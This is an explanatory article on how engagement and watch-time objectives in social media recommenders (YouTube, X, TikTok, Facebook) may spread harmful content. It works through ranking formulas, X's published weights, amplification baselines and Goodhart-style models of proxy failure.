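# Engagement and Watch Time as Recommendation Objectives, and the Spread of Harmful Content

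## Recommendation objectives and harmful exposure

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items each user sees on an online platform. Recommenders fill the YouTube home page, TikTok's For You page and the main feeds of Facebook, Instagram and X. They exist because people upload far more than anyone could look at, which is why *Recommended Selves* (2026) describes them as engines for allocating attention. Most large platforms order items mainly by the engagement they are predicted to get, such as clicks, viewing time, likes, shares and replies. Critics hold that this objective spreads harmful material, because people often react most to things that anger or upset them. Whether the critics are right depends partly on the evidence, but also on what counts as harmful and what the feed is compared with.

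### From a pool of items to an ordered feed

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) divides the process into four stages. The platform first removes items that break its moderation rules. A quick, rough computation then picks plausible candidates from the remaining items, which can number in the billions. In the ranking stage, the system gives each candidate a ranking score, meant to capture the value of showing that item to this user at this moment, and sorts the candidates by score. Finally, the system adjusts the order for secondary goals such as variety, so that one prolific poster does not fill the screen.

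The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* gives the standard explanation for why platforms optimise for engagement. A company may want advertising revenue, satisfied users who return, and perhaps some civic benefit, but nobody can trace these outcomes to a single item in one person's feed. Engagement can be observed for every item shown, because the user either clicks or doesn't, and stays or scrolls on. From a large record of these observations, software can estimate how people like this user have reacted to posts like this one. Platforms usually predict several behaviours at once and combine the predictions in a weighted formula.

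Engagement predictions are poor for any single person. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. The predictions are much better in aggregate, across millions of people, and at that scale even a slight bias toward harmful material would add up.

### What the number stands for

Suppose Ana opens a video app to learn how to fix a dripping tap. She watches a four-minute repair video to the end. The app then plays a compilation of strangers fighting in car parks. She watches eleven minutes of it and comments that somebody should have called the police.

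Ana's clicks, the minutes she watched and her comment all count as engagement. Watch time counts only the minutes, fifteen for the session. Platforms favour different measures. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, YouTube ranks videos by expected watch time, so a video Ana ignores counts as zero and one she abandons after a minute counts as one minute, while Facebook combines likes, reactions, reshares and comments. Moehring and colleagues report that TikTok's two key metrics are time spent and retention, or whether users come back.

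The company wants Ana to return next week and see advertisements when she does. The system can't optimise for that directly, so it optimises a measurable proxy, the fifteen minutes she spends watching. A proxy can improve when the outcome it stands for does not. If Ana goes to bed irritated and deletes the app a month later, the system will have counted those fifteen minutes as a success when they were a sign that she might leave.

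In formal models, platform utility is whatever the modeller assumes the platform is trying to maximise, minus the costs included in the model. For Ana's evening, it might be the advertising revenue from fifteen minutes of viewing, minus the expense of dealing with complaints about the fight video. Outsiders rarely see a company's real objective, so a model's conclusions about what a platform will tolerate depend heavily on the modeller's assumptions.

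Ana watched fights for eleven minutes and plumbing for four, so her revealed preference, the one an observer infers from her behaviour, is for fights. Her stated preference is what she says when asked, and if the app surveyed her the next morning, she might well ask for more repairs and no more brawls. Neither is automatically her real preference. People misreport their tastes, and Ana may have enjoyed the fights more than she cares to admit. But behaviour is often ambiguous in a way that a direct answer is not. Moehring and colleagues point out that users comment both on things they like and on things they dislike, so a system that simply counts comments would treat a disapproving comment from Ana as a sign that she liked the video.

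### What counts as harmful

Harmful exposure means the number or share of views that go to content judged harmful under a stated definition. The number can rise while the share stays the same. If a new ranking keeps Ana scrolling through 200 posts instead of 100, and 6% are harmful in both cases, she sees twelve harmful posts instead of six.

How harm is defined makes a larger difference. Some content is illegal, though what is illegal varies by country. Other content is legal but breaks the platform's rules, and the company can change the measured amount of harm by editing those rules. Borderline content comes close to being prohibited but is still allowed. Other content does no damage on one viewing but may do a good deal when someone watches hundreds of similar videos, for example about dieting or loneliness. Moehring and colleagues classify this last kind as harmful usage, because no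 single item needs to be objectionable.

In principle, moderation removes illegal and rule-breaking items before ranking begins. That leaves the ranking stage with whatever moderators missed, borderline material, and material that harms only through repetition. The argument over engagement ranking is therefore largely about the categories that are hardest to define.

Different definitions of harmful exposure can produce very different counts. *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) describes a confidential TikTok review of the account of a 16-year-old who killed himself in February 2022. He had viewed more than 7,500 videos in the preceding two weeks. Of these, 10% broke the company's rules against normalising suicide or self-harm, and 73% had themes of sadness or personal struggle. The count of harmful views is roughly 750 if it includes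 only rule-breaking videos, but about 5,500 if it includes every video with those themes. The larger figure surely includes videos that would do most viewers no harm and might comfort some of them, while the smaller one leaves out the many sad videos that broke no rules.

Users' own reports give different numbers again. Arturo Bejar led safety engineering at Facebook until 2015 and later consulted for Instagram. In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), he told a US Senate subcommittee that well over 90% of the issues people reported during his first period at the company broke no policy. In half of the experiences that teenagers flagged as most intense, the content looked benign to outside observers. He also testified that 51% of Instagram users surveyed reported a negative experience every week, whereas the company preferred to publish a far narrower measure.

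The 51% figure appears to come from a 2021 internal survey, whose slides became public as a court exhibit (Meta, 2024). Meta's researchers asked each respondent about five issues drawn at random from a list of 22, and 51.6% said they had encountered at least one of the five in the past seven days. The list covers bullying, self-harm and unwanted sexual advances, but also seeing too many advertisements and having the app crash. Respondents said 68.6% of the unwanted advances occurred in direct messages, which involved no feed ranking. The figure therefore overstates harm from recommendations by counting crashes and private messages, but it may also understate that harm because each respondent answered about at most five of the 22 issues.

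A different approach defines harm as exposure to content that a particular viewer would rather avoid. In *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems*, Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues (2025) matched film ratings with warnings from Does the Dog Die?, a website whose visitors vote on whether a film contains, for example, the death of an animal. This approach avoids disputes over what counts as hate speech or misinformation, but it does not account for harm to anyone other than the viewer.

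### Amplified compared with what?

Amplification is the extra exposure content gets under one ranking compared with a stated baseline, though people often leave the baseline out. EU DisinfoLab's *Mapping Algorithmic Amplification* (2025) surveyed academics, campaigning organisations and platforms and found no standard definition among them.

The omission can reverse a result. Suppose Ana's app also lets her follow accounts, and that six of every hundred posts in her ranked feed are harmful under some agreed definition. She follows mostly friends and plumbers, and a chronological feed of their latest hundred posts contains only two harmful ones. A feed of a hundred posts drawn at random from the whole platform contains eight. The ranked feed triples her harmful exposure compared with the chronological feed (6 ÷ 2 = 3), but cuts it by a quarter compared with the random feed (6 ÷ 8 = 0.75).

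The gap arises because the two baselines draw on different pools of accounts. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), the random baseline divides a user's attention among all accounts in proportion to how much each one posts. The chronological baseline applies the same rule only to accounts the user follows, so it is in effect a random draw from accounts the user has chosen. The paper's data did not record who followed whom, so the model counts a user as following an account if she engaged with it in the previous period. She could engage only with posts that had reached her, so the chronological baseline may partly reflect the earlier ranking, even though it is meant to be unranked.

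Neither baseline is neutral. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?*, note that chronological feeds reward accounts that post often, have no defence against spam, and can contain a higher proportion of borderline content than more sophisticated rankings. On YouTube, a chronological feed of every new upload would be useless. The chronological comparison works best on a platform like X, where users follow accounts and can switch between chronological and ranked feeds. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, report that X's algorithm amplified toxic posts relative to the feed of followed accounts. This is a reasonable way to measure what ranking adds to a user's own selection, but it doesn't show whether X's ranking picks out toxic posts from the platform at large.

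In *Making Amplification Measurable*, published a year after their first article, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) offer a tighter definition of relative algorithmic amplification as the change in distribution when one algorithm replaces another while user behaviour stays constant. The last condition is hard to meet because people learn what a new ranking rewards and adjust what they post and click, which took three to six months in some experiments. A two-week comparison and a year-long one can therefore produce different results and both be correct.

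### The causal chain

The case against engagement ranking rests on three linked claims: harmful content raises engagement, a system that ranks by engagement therefore shows more of it, and the platform benefits from leaving the system unchanged. Any one of these could be false even if the other two are true.

There is decent evidence that harmful content draws more engagement. In a 2018 note quoted by Moehring and colleagues, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook's research found engagement rising as content got closer to what the platform prohibits, even among people who said afterwards that they disliked it. In an experiment that one of the researchers describes in ProMarket, a browser extension hid toxic posts and comments from users of Facebook, X and YouTube, and their engagement fell. But some kinds of harmful content put people off. In a fan-fiction archive that Kovacs and colleagues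 studied, where the average story had about 150 recorded likes, stories with a warning for abuse drew roughly 24 more likes than chance would predict, while stories with a warning for death drew 40 fewer. Warnings on fiction are very different from self-harm videos in a teenager's feed, but these results are a reason to test the link between harm and engagement separately for each kind of material.

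Even where harmful content engages the average user, optimising for engagement may not increase exposure to it. A personalised system predicts what each individual will do, so someone who always scrolls past fights should see few of them. Moderation and deliberate demotion can also cancel any increase. The platform matters as well as the objective. Kovacs and colleagues cite an earlier study of far-right content in which YouTube's recommender amplified extreme material but Reddit's and Gab's did not.

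The third link is financial. Platforms funded by advertising earn more when people stay longer, and Moehring and colleagues add that longer stays yield more data for targeting advertisements. But harmful content can also hurt the platform, for example by driving away disgusted users. Some formal models represent this as a harm penalty, an amount subtracted from platform utility for each unit of harmful exposure. If the penalty is large enough, a purely self-interested company would clean up its feed unprompted. Bejar, an experienced insider, told the senators that he did not believe his proposed reforms would significantly affect the revenue or profits of Meta and its peers, but he gave no figures. If he is right, the financial motive would not explain why the harm persists, even if the first two links hold. His own explanation is that Meta manages by metrics and overlooks what it does not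 measure, so he proposed a legal duty to survey teenagers about their experiences and publish the results every quarter.

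## How watch time and engagement become a ranking score

The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published more of its ranking code than other large platforms, so its For You feed is a good example of the full process. In notes published with the code, X (2026) describes what happens each time someone opens the feed.

The software first loads the user's recent likes, replies and other actions, along with the list of accounts they follow. It then gathers candidates from two sources. One holds recent posts in memory and returns those from followed accounts. The other searches the rest of the platform with a pair of neural networks: one turns the user's history into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for every post. For a user list u and a post list v, the system computes the dot product:

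u · v = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ

Posts with the highest products join the candidate pool. Past engagement therefore shapes the feed before any scoring begins, because a post outside the pool cannot appear in the feed.

The system removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from blocked or muted accounts, then passes the rest to a ranking model. For each post, the model predicts the probability that the user will take each of fifteen actions, including liking, replying, reposting, watching the video, following the author, muting the author and reporting the post. A separate step multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. The system then makes some adjustments to the totals, sorts the posts, keeps the top ones and checks a last time for spam, violence and gore.

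*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an analysis of the code X released in August 2026, describes how scoring narrows a few thousand candidate posts to 50, of which 35 are shown to the user. The other 15 are spares to replace posts that fail the final check.

### From clicks to watch time

A video's ranking depends on which behaviour the platform predicts. YouTube's early recommender rewarded clicks, but in 2012 the company made watch time the main goal because viewers click before they have seen any of the video. Clicks therefore measure the appeal of the title and thumbnail, and a misleading thumbnail can attract many clicks from people who leave within seconds.

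Suppose Ana's video app has one free slot at the top of her home page and two candidates for it. Video A shows neighbours quarrelling over a fence. People like Ana click on it 10% of the time and then watch for three minutes on average. Video B is a guide to bathroom repairs, which they click on 6% of the time and watch for eight minutes. The expected watch time of a video is the chance of a click multiplied by the average minutes per click:

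- Video A: 0.10 × 3 = 0.30 minutes
- Video B: 0.06 × 8 = 0.48 minutes

Over a thousand showings, video A (the quarrel) gets 100 clicks and 300 minutes of watch time, while video B (the repairs) gets 60 clicks and 480 minutes. Ranking by clicks puts A first, but ranking by watch time puts B first.

Ranking by watch time also favors longer videos. If viewers watch all of a three-minute video but stop eight minutes into a forty-minute one, the longer video scores higher even though they watched only a fifth of it.

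### How YouTube's 2016 system estimated watch time

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) described how YouTube turned this goal into one a neural network could learn. One network picked candidate videos and another ranked them. The ranking network used a modified form of logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome.

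In the ordinary version, each showing of a video is one training example, positive if the user clicked and negative if not, and all examples count equally. Covington and colleagues instead weighted each positive example by the time the user spent watching, and gave each negative example a weight of one.

Say the platform showed the video N times and got k clicks, with watch times T₁ to Tₖ. Write ΣT for the total of those watch times, and suppose that the model assigns the same number p to every showing. Training looks for the p that minimises the weighted loss:

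L(p) = −ΣT · log p − (N − k) · log(1 − p)

At the minimum the derivative is zero, so ΣT / p = (N − k) / (1 − p). Rearranging gives the odds, which are p divided by 1 − p:

odds = ΣT / (N − k)

Without the weights, the top of this fraction would be k, the number of clicks, and the odds would be the ordinary odds of a click. With them, the top is total minutes watched. Now divide top and bottom by N. The top becomes the average watch time per showing, E[T], with every ignored showing counted as zero minutes. The bottom becomes 1 − P, where P is the share of showings that led to a click:

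odds = E[T] / (1 − P) ≈ E[T] × (1 + P) ≈ E[T] when P is small

So the learned odds are roughly the expected watch time. For Ana's two videos, the method gives 300 ÷ 900 = 0.33 for A and 480 ÷ 940 = 0.51 for B. The true values are 0.30 and 0.48, so both estimates are slightly high but in the right order.

The estimate is always too high, and the error grows with a video's click rate. If two videos have the same expected watch time, the one with the higher click rate gets the higher score. The error hardly matters at click rates of a few per cent, but at 50% the estimate would be double the true figure.

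Logistic regression computes the logarithm of the odds, so YouTube's system applied the exponential function when it served recommendations. The result is the odds, which can exceed one, although *Deep Neural Networks for Youtube Recommendations (Paper Summary)* (2017) describes it as a probability. If the training data measured time in minutes, a score of 2.5 means about two and a half minutes of expected viewing.

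The real network estimated the odds from many features at once, such as the last video the user watched, rather than learning a separate p for each video. The derivation therefore shows the target of training, which the model may not reach for every user.

Other companies have since tried to predict watch time directly. According to Shaped's *Optimizing Video Recommendation Systems*, the streaming service Tubi replaced a weighted loss with Tweedie regression, a method for quantities that are often exactly zero and otherwise vary widely. Watch time rose by 0.15% and revenue by 0.4%, while a simpler measure of conversions dipped slightly. Shaped sells recommendation software, but gains this small are believable. They suggest that the older weighted loss already worked reasonably well.

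### Adding satisfaction

Watch time can't distinguish three minutes that a viewer enjoyed from three minutes that they regretted. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) described a Google system that predicted clicks and viewing time as signs of engagement, and likes and ratings as signs of satisfaction. The system predicted several behaviours because each one, according to the paper, "does not independently reflect true user utility".

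When a single network predicts many behaviours, what helps it predict clicks may make it worse at predicting ratings. The researchers therefore split part of the network into several smaller networks, called experts. For each behaviour, the system learned how much to use each expert.

The researchers also had to account for an item's position in the list. People click on the first item partly because it is first, so a model trained on those clicks learns to favour whatever the previous model put at the top. During training, they fed each item's position into a small side network, which estimated how much position contributed to clicks. They left position out when the system made live recommendations.

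The last step combined the predictions into one number. Google's system multiplied them together, with weights that engineers tuned by hand to balance engagement and satisfaction. One way to write a weighted product of two predictions is:

score = p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂

Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, w₁ log p₁ + w₂ log p₂. In a product, one prediction close to zero can give a video a low score even if it does well on everything else. In a plain sum of the predictions, a large value for one behaviour can make up for almost nothing on another, so a video that people watch for a long time but never like could still rank highly.

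The 2019 design broadened what YouTube measured, although likes are also a form of engagement and only a small minority of viewers leave them. Google has kept the general approach. *Improving Training Stability for Multitask Ranking Models in Recommender Systems* (Gilmer, Wei and colleagues, 2023) describes work on a YouTube ranking model that still predicts several behaviours together. The paper is mainly about how training tends to break down as such models grow.

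### The weighted sum

Many platforms add instead of multiplying. For a user u and an item i, the general formula is:

score(u, i) = Σ wₐ × P(a | u, i)

Here a is an action, P(a | u, i) is the predicted probability that user u will take that action on seeing item i, and wₐ is the weight the company gives the action. For time spent, the formula uses a predicted amount instead of a probability.

In Ana's example, suppose the company decides to encourage conversation. People like Ana reply to the quarrel 2% of the times it is shown and to the repair guide 0.5% of the time. The company gives each expected minute of viewing a weight of 1 and each expected reply a weight of 20.

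| | Video A (quarrel) | Video B (repairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 10% | 6% |
| Expected watch time | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Reply term | 0.02 × 20 = 0.40 | 0.005 × 20 = 0.10 |
| Score with replies | 0.70 | 0.58 |

The quarrel ranks first again. The two videos tie when a reply has a weight of 12, since A trails by 0.18 on watch time and leads by 0.015 on the chance of a reply, and 0.18 ÷ 0.015 = 12. Ana and the videos haven't changed, so the order depends on whether someone at the company thinks a reply is worth more or less than twelve minutes of viewing.

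Companies can't determine from past clicks alone how much weight to give each kind of engagement. They choose a set of weights, test it on a random group of users, and measure the effect on outcomes they care about, such as how often people return. They also adjust the weights frequently, sometimes with large effects, as with Facebook's 2018 decision to favour comments and reshares.

A weight also reflects how common an action is, not only how much the platform values it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that X gives rare actions large weights because they would otherwise barely affect the total. The formula multiplies these weights by predicted probabilities for one viewer, not by the number of likes or reports a post has already received. A claim that circulated in August 2026, when X's weights were −234 for a report and 0.5 for a like, was therefore wrong to say that one report cancels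 468 likes. If X's model predicts a 5% chance that Ana will like a post and a 0.01% chance that she will report it, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts 0.0234. The two nearly cancel, even though the predicted probability of a like is 500 times that of a report.

### X's published weights

Twitter released its recommendation code on March 31, 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan examined it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* and found a standard engagement-prediction system, but no major platform had published its formula before. Twitter had to publish the formula separately because it changed the weights too often to keep them in the code.

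CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from a research centre at New York University, reports that a reply first counted as much as 27 retweets, but Twitter soon revised the weights. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives the new weights as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 12 for a visit to the author's profile that led to further activity, and 13.5 for a reply, half its earlier value relative to a retweet. Social Media Today lists a weight of 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with. A post likely to start an exchange could therefore outscore one that many more people would only like.

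The code also multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Narayanan warned that this does not mean two to four times the audience. Doubling the score of a post that was already first in someone's feed changes nothing, but doubling the score of one that had just missed the cutoff may get it shown.

Musk promised regular updates, but X made few changes to the 2023 code until it published a new system in January 2026. The researchers quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) thought that release was of little use for understanding how X worked. In May, X issued notes that gave the formula without numbers. It released the numbers in August, along with much of the code that filters posts. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes a TechCrunch report that the August release made the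 public codebase 10 to 15 times larger.

Truman Dickerson, a Business Insider reporter whose findings appear in Social Media Today, went through the August weights. Copying a link to a post counted for 20. Replies, quotations and shares by private message counted for 5, a new follow for 4, a repost for 1 and a like for 0.5. A block counted for −31, "not interested" for −43, a mute for −59 and a report for −234. Likes and reposts had the same weights as in 2023, but a reply had dropped from 27 times a like to 10 times. If two people followed each other, a predicted reply to an original post counted for 20 instead of 5.

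The 2023 formula appeared not to predict whether users would pause on a post, and Narayanan welcomed the omission. He argued that ranking by such involuntary signals promotes trashy content that people stare at but would never choose to share. X now includes the signal. Each predicted second spent on a post adds 0.004 to its score. A certain like would add as much as 125 seconds, but X can only estimate the chance of a like, and a 1% chance adds 0.005, as much as 1.25 predicted seconds. Unless X rescales the time prediction before adding it to the score, the time someone spends staring at a post could easily count for more than the chance that they will like it.

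The sum is also not the end of the scoring. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes five further adjustments:

- If the negative predictions outweigh the positive ones, the system squeezes the post's score into a narrow band just above zero, below every other post.
- One post from a small account may get a lift to around the fifteenth place, so that new authors have some chance of an audience.
- A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third 43.75%, and so on down to 25%.
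- Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75% of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow.
- A final reshuffle trades some score for variety, so that similar posts don't crowd together.

X still applies many hand-set numbers to its ranking model's predictions. It wrote in its May notes that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", which may be true of the information that goes into the model.

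The weights have continued to change. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick about the early December 2026 release, lists the penalty for "not interested" as −43.2 in August, −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in December. The first two increases are exactly 10%, and the last is 5%. Such round percentages suggest that people adjust the weights by hand and check the results, rather than having a model learn them from data.

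Only the ratios between weights affect the order of a feed, so a headline about one weight can easily mislead. Between August and December, the penalty for a predicted "not interested" grew in absolute terms but shrank relative to likes, because the weight of a like rose proportionally more, from 0.5 to 0.708. A predicted "not interested" offset 86 predicted likes in August and 79 in December. The weight for copying a link stayed at 20, so the penalty grew by more than a quarter relative to that action.

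Outsiders cannot confirm that X runs the published settings, and Mick notes that at least one relevant switch is missing from the public code. Nobody can use the code alone to explain why a given post reached a given person, since that would require the user's history and the full production model. Still, the releases show what X chooses to reward, which is far more than its competitors have disclosed.

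### Where harm enters

Nothing in the weighted sum measures harm. In 2023 the formula gave the probability of a reply a weight of 13.5, whether the reply was likely to be thanks or abuse.

The negative terms come closest to accounting for harm. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that Ana will press "not interested" on the quarrel video and no chance that she will press it on the repair guide, and the company gives this action a weight of −40. The quarrel loses 0.20 and falls from 0.70 to 0.50, behind the guide at 0.58. But this penalty reflects only Ana's likely objection. Her brother enjoys quarrels and would never press the button, so the video keeps its 0.70 in his feed. Viewers who don't object, such as someone delighted by a fake cancer cure or a depressed teenager who wants more videos about despair, generate no penalty, however much the material harms them or other people.

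Platforms mostly handle harm somewhere else, with separate software that labels posts as spam, violent, abusive and so on. A platform can then remove a labelled post or demote it. In simplified form:

final score = d(i) × Σ wₐ × P(a | u, i)

The factor d(i) is 1 for an ordinary post, 0 for one the platform removes, and something in between for one it demotes. In Ana's case, any demotion of more than about 17% would put the quarrel below the repair guide, because 0.58 ÷ 0.70 is roughly 0.83. Because this kind of demotion is proportional, a post that is engaging enough can overcome it. If the platform halves the scores of borderline posts, a borderline post three times as engaging as its neighbours will still rank above them.

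X's visibility rules determine whether a post is shown, hidden behind a warning or dropped. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found one set of rules for posts from accounts the user follows and another for all other posts, with 26 fewer checks in the first set. The extra checks on other posts include spam detectors designed to catch as much spam as possible, even if they produce more false alarms. Those false alarms are easier to justify for a stranger's post than for one the user asked to see. But having fewer checks on followed accounts also means that people who follow abusive accounts get less protection from them than people who don't.

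The December release contains a stronger measure, called "negativity", which X had not switched on. Mick describes it as a 70% cut to strangers' posts that attract more than seven reposts per hundred likes, or far more link clicks than usual. It would treat these engagement patterns as evidence of harm, even though the main formula rewards reposts.

Another new measure changes the formula. X labels posts that fish for replies, and according to its description, predicted replies to such posts "are not counted". If Ana's app did the same to the quarrel video, the video would lose its whole reply term and its score would drop to 0.30. Mick thinks X has probably activated this rule but could not confirm it.

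Outsiders have usually known less about these filters than about the engagement formula. In 2023 Twitter withheld even the training code for most of its violation detectors, saying people would use it to evade them. Narayanan considered this a significant gap, because platforms increasingly demote borderline posts quietly instead of deleting them. The August 2026 release narrowed the gap at X. Social Media Today reported that the company also began testing a tool that shows users which labels X has applied to their accounts and posts.

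Keeping the two systems separate lets engineers tighten a rule on gore without retraining the model that predicts likes, and it means a ban applies however high a post scores. The drawback is that the ranking model has no separate way to catch harmful posts that a detector misses. When that happens, d(i) stays at 1 and the post keeps its full engagement score, including any boost from the replies of people it upset.

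## Why engagement scores can favour harmful content

A harmful post that escapes detection could still rank low if people ignored it. Its rank depends partly on statistics, because an imperfect proxy such as engagement can be most misleading for the highest-scoring posts, and partly on what catches people's attention.

### A good proxy can fail at the top

Suppose Ana's app has five videos to choose from. Each has a value to her, meaning how glad she would be on reflection to have watched it, and a separate pull on her attention, which might come from suspense or shock. The app can't measure either one and records only her behaviour, which depends on the sum of the two.

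| Video | Value to Ana | Pull on attention | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-park fights | −1 | 10 | 9 |
| Tap repair guide | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Soup recipe | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Blurred holiday clip | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Silent test footage | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Across all five videos, the score is a fair guide to value (correlation 0.42), but among the top three, higher scores tend to go with lower value (correlation −0.79). If the app shows Ana the top three, she gets an average value of 3.3, compared with an expected 2.0 from a random pick. If it plays only the highest-scoring video, she gets the fights, the only video that would leave her worse off.

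El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out when this happens. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the measure as

M = G + ξ

where G is the true goal and ξ is the discrepancy, which corresponds to the pull in Ana's table. They then ask how well M tracks G among the items with the highest M. The answer depends on the tails of the two distributions, or how often very large values turn up.

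If the goal and the discrepancy between score and goal both follow a normal distribution, the correlation between score and goal fades so slowly among the top scorers that picking them remains worthwhile. If the goal has a ceiling and the discrepancy has a somewhat heavier tail, selecting more strictly eventually stops helping. If the discrepancy follows a power law, so that enormous values are rare but not negligible, the average value of the chosen items rises at first as selection gets stricter, then falls back to what a random choice would give. If the goal has the heavier tail, the score works very well even among the very highest scores.

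A repair video can save Ana only so much trouble, so its value probably has a ceiling. Whether pull has a heavy tail is an empirical question that can't be answered from the theorems. If it does, the proxy has to track the goal extremely closely. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that with a correlation of 0.9 between the two, selecting less than roughly the top half can be counterproductive. Safely selecting the top 1% would need a correlation of 0.99995. X's feed is about that selective, since it shows 35 posts out of a few thousand candidates.

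These results assume that value and pull are independent, which is doubtful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops this assumption and finds that a heavy-tailed discrepancy can still make selection harmful. In its example, however, the goal falls faster when the tail is lighter, so the relationship between the goal and the discrepancy matters as well as how heavy the tail is.

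El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender whose designers underestimate how much past viewing shapes a user's tastes. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. But the version that did best on the measure scored only 986 on the goal, while another version scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this result suggestive rather than compelling, which seems right for a toy model.

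Real platforms show hints of the same pattern. Facebook has published its 20 most-viewed posts and links every quarter since 2021. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023), written by a former platform data scientist, reports that an analysis found 60–80% of the posts failed basic checks, for example because the account was anonymous or the material was copied. Copied material isn't necessarily harmful, but we would expect to find it among the top posts if they ranked highly for reasons other than their value.

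### Two systems in one user

The table does not explain why Ana would watch something that leaves her worse off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the problem to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips because a guest has emptied it, when the guest may have been hoping that somebody would take it away.

Their model splits the user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. System 2 is deliberate, looks ahead, and decides whether to open the app in the first place. Only system 2's gains and losses count as the user's welfare. Items arrive one at a time, and four quantities determine what happens:

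- Value (v̄) is the average benefit system 2 gets from an item while it still wants more.
- The outside option (W) is what the user would gain by doing something else for the same time.
- Span (q) is the probability, after each item, that system 2 wants another.
- Moreishness (p) is the probability that an item appeals to system 1. When it does, the user goes straight to the next item without considering whether to leave.

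A session has two phases. In the first, system 2 wants to be there. It has a 1 − q chance of being finished after each item, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v̄ − W. In the second phase, system 2 has had enough, but the user stays until an item fails to grip system 1. This phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W in lost time. Expected welfare S and session length T are therefore:

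E[S] = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the first expression is negative, system 2 foresees the loss and stays away, so both quantities are zero.

If W = 1, v̄ = 3 and q = 0.5, Ana wants two videos on average and gains 2 from each after allowing for lost time. Suppose the app then makes its videos more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness (p) | Videos watched | Ana's welfare |
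|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Engagement triples while Ana's welfare falls to zero, and then she quits. Engagement peaks at the setting where she would be just as well off without the app. A company that tracked only session length would see steady improvement and then not understand why she left.

Better content can produce the same figures. If moreishness is zero and span rises to 5/6, Ana again watches six videos, but her welfare is 12. The company can't tell from session length alone which situation it is in.

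Moreishness isn't always bad, either. Suppose gripping videos are also more enjoyable, so value rises steadily from 3 at p = 0 towards 5 as p approaches 1. Ana is then best off at p = 0.5, where she watches three videos and her welfare is 5. Engagement keeps growing until p reaches about 0.88, where she watches nine or ten videos and gains nothing.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, engagement-maximising content can be worse for the user only if it is more moreish or has both a longer span and a lower value. The second case can occur even if the user has no impulsive system. If the app replaces one clear repair guide with a drawn-out series, raising span to 0.75 and cutting value to 1.5, Ana watches four videos instead of two and her welfare falls from 4 to 2.

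They also show when engagement is a good guide. If no content has moreishness above α, and the value of all content is within β of some typical value v₀, then maximising engagement costs the user at most

2β · E[T] + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

where E[T] is the session length under the content that is best for the user. With α = 0.05, β = 0.1, v₀ = 3 and a session of two videos, the loss is at most 0.56, out of a welfare of about 4. A platform full of mildly moreish videos of similar quality could maximise watch time with a fairly clear conscience.

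In this model, the company running the platform wants its users to be happy, rather than to profit at their expense, but it mistakes long sessions for happiness. In testimony on openparliament.ca, a Meta representative told a Canadian parliamentary committee that it was "just plain wrong" to say the company prioritises hateful content for profit. Even if that is true, the feed could still leave people worse off.

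The model leaves out habit formation and concerns wasted time more than harmful material. It also covers how long people stay, whereas *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) models which item they pick. Users weigh an item's lasting worth against its temptation, so they may pick a tempting item over a better one. Recommending only worthy items also fails, because users may not get around to them. One of the three researchers, for example, rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD and returned it unwatched four months later.

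*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) finds that optimising for engagement can greatly reduce the value users get from recommendations, even when temptation plays no part. In its model, a platform learns users' tastes from their choices. Mixing in some riskier items, which a few users might love, recovers much of the lost value and reduces engagement only slightly.

### What catches attention

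The usual explanations for why harmful content might strongly attract attention are curiosity, threat, outrage and the urge to reply. Each can draw people to content they don't approve of. A person may stare at a post, open its comments or argue with its author while wishing it had never appeared.

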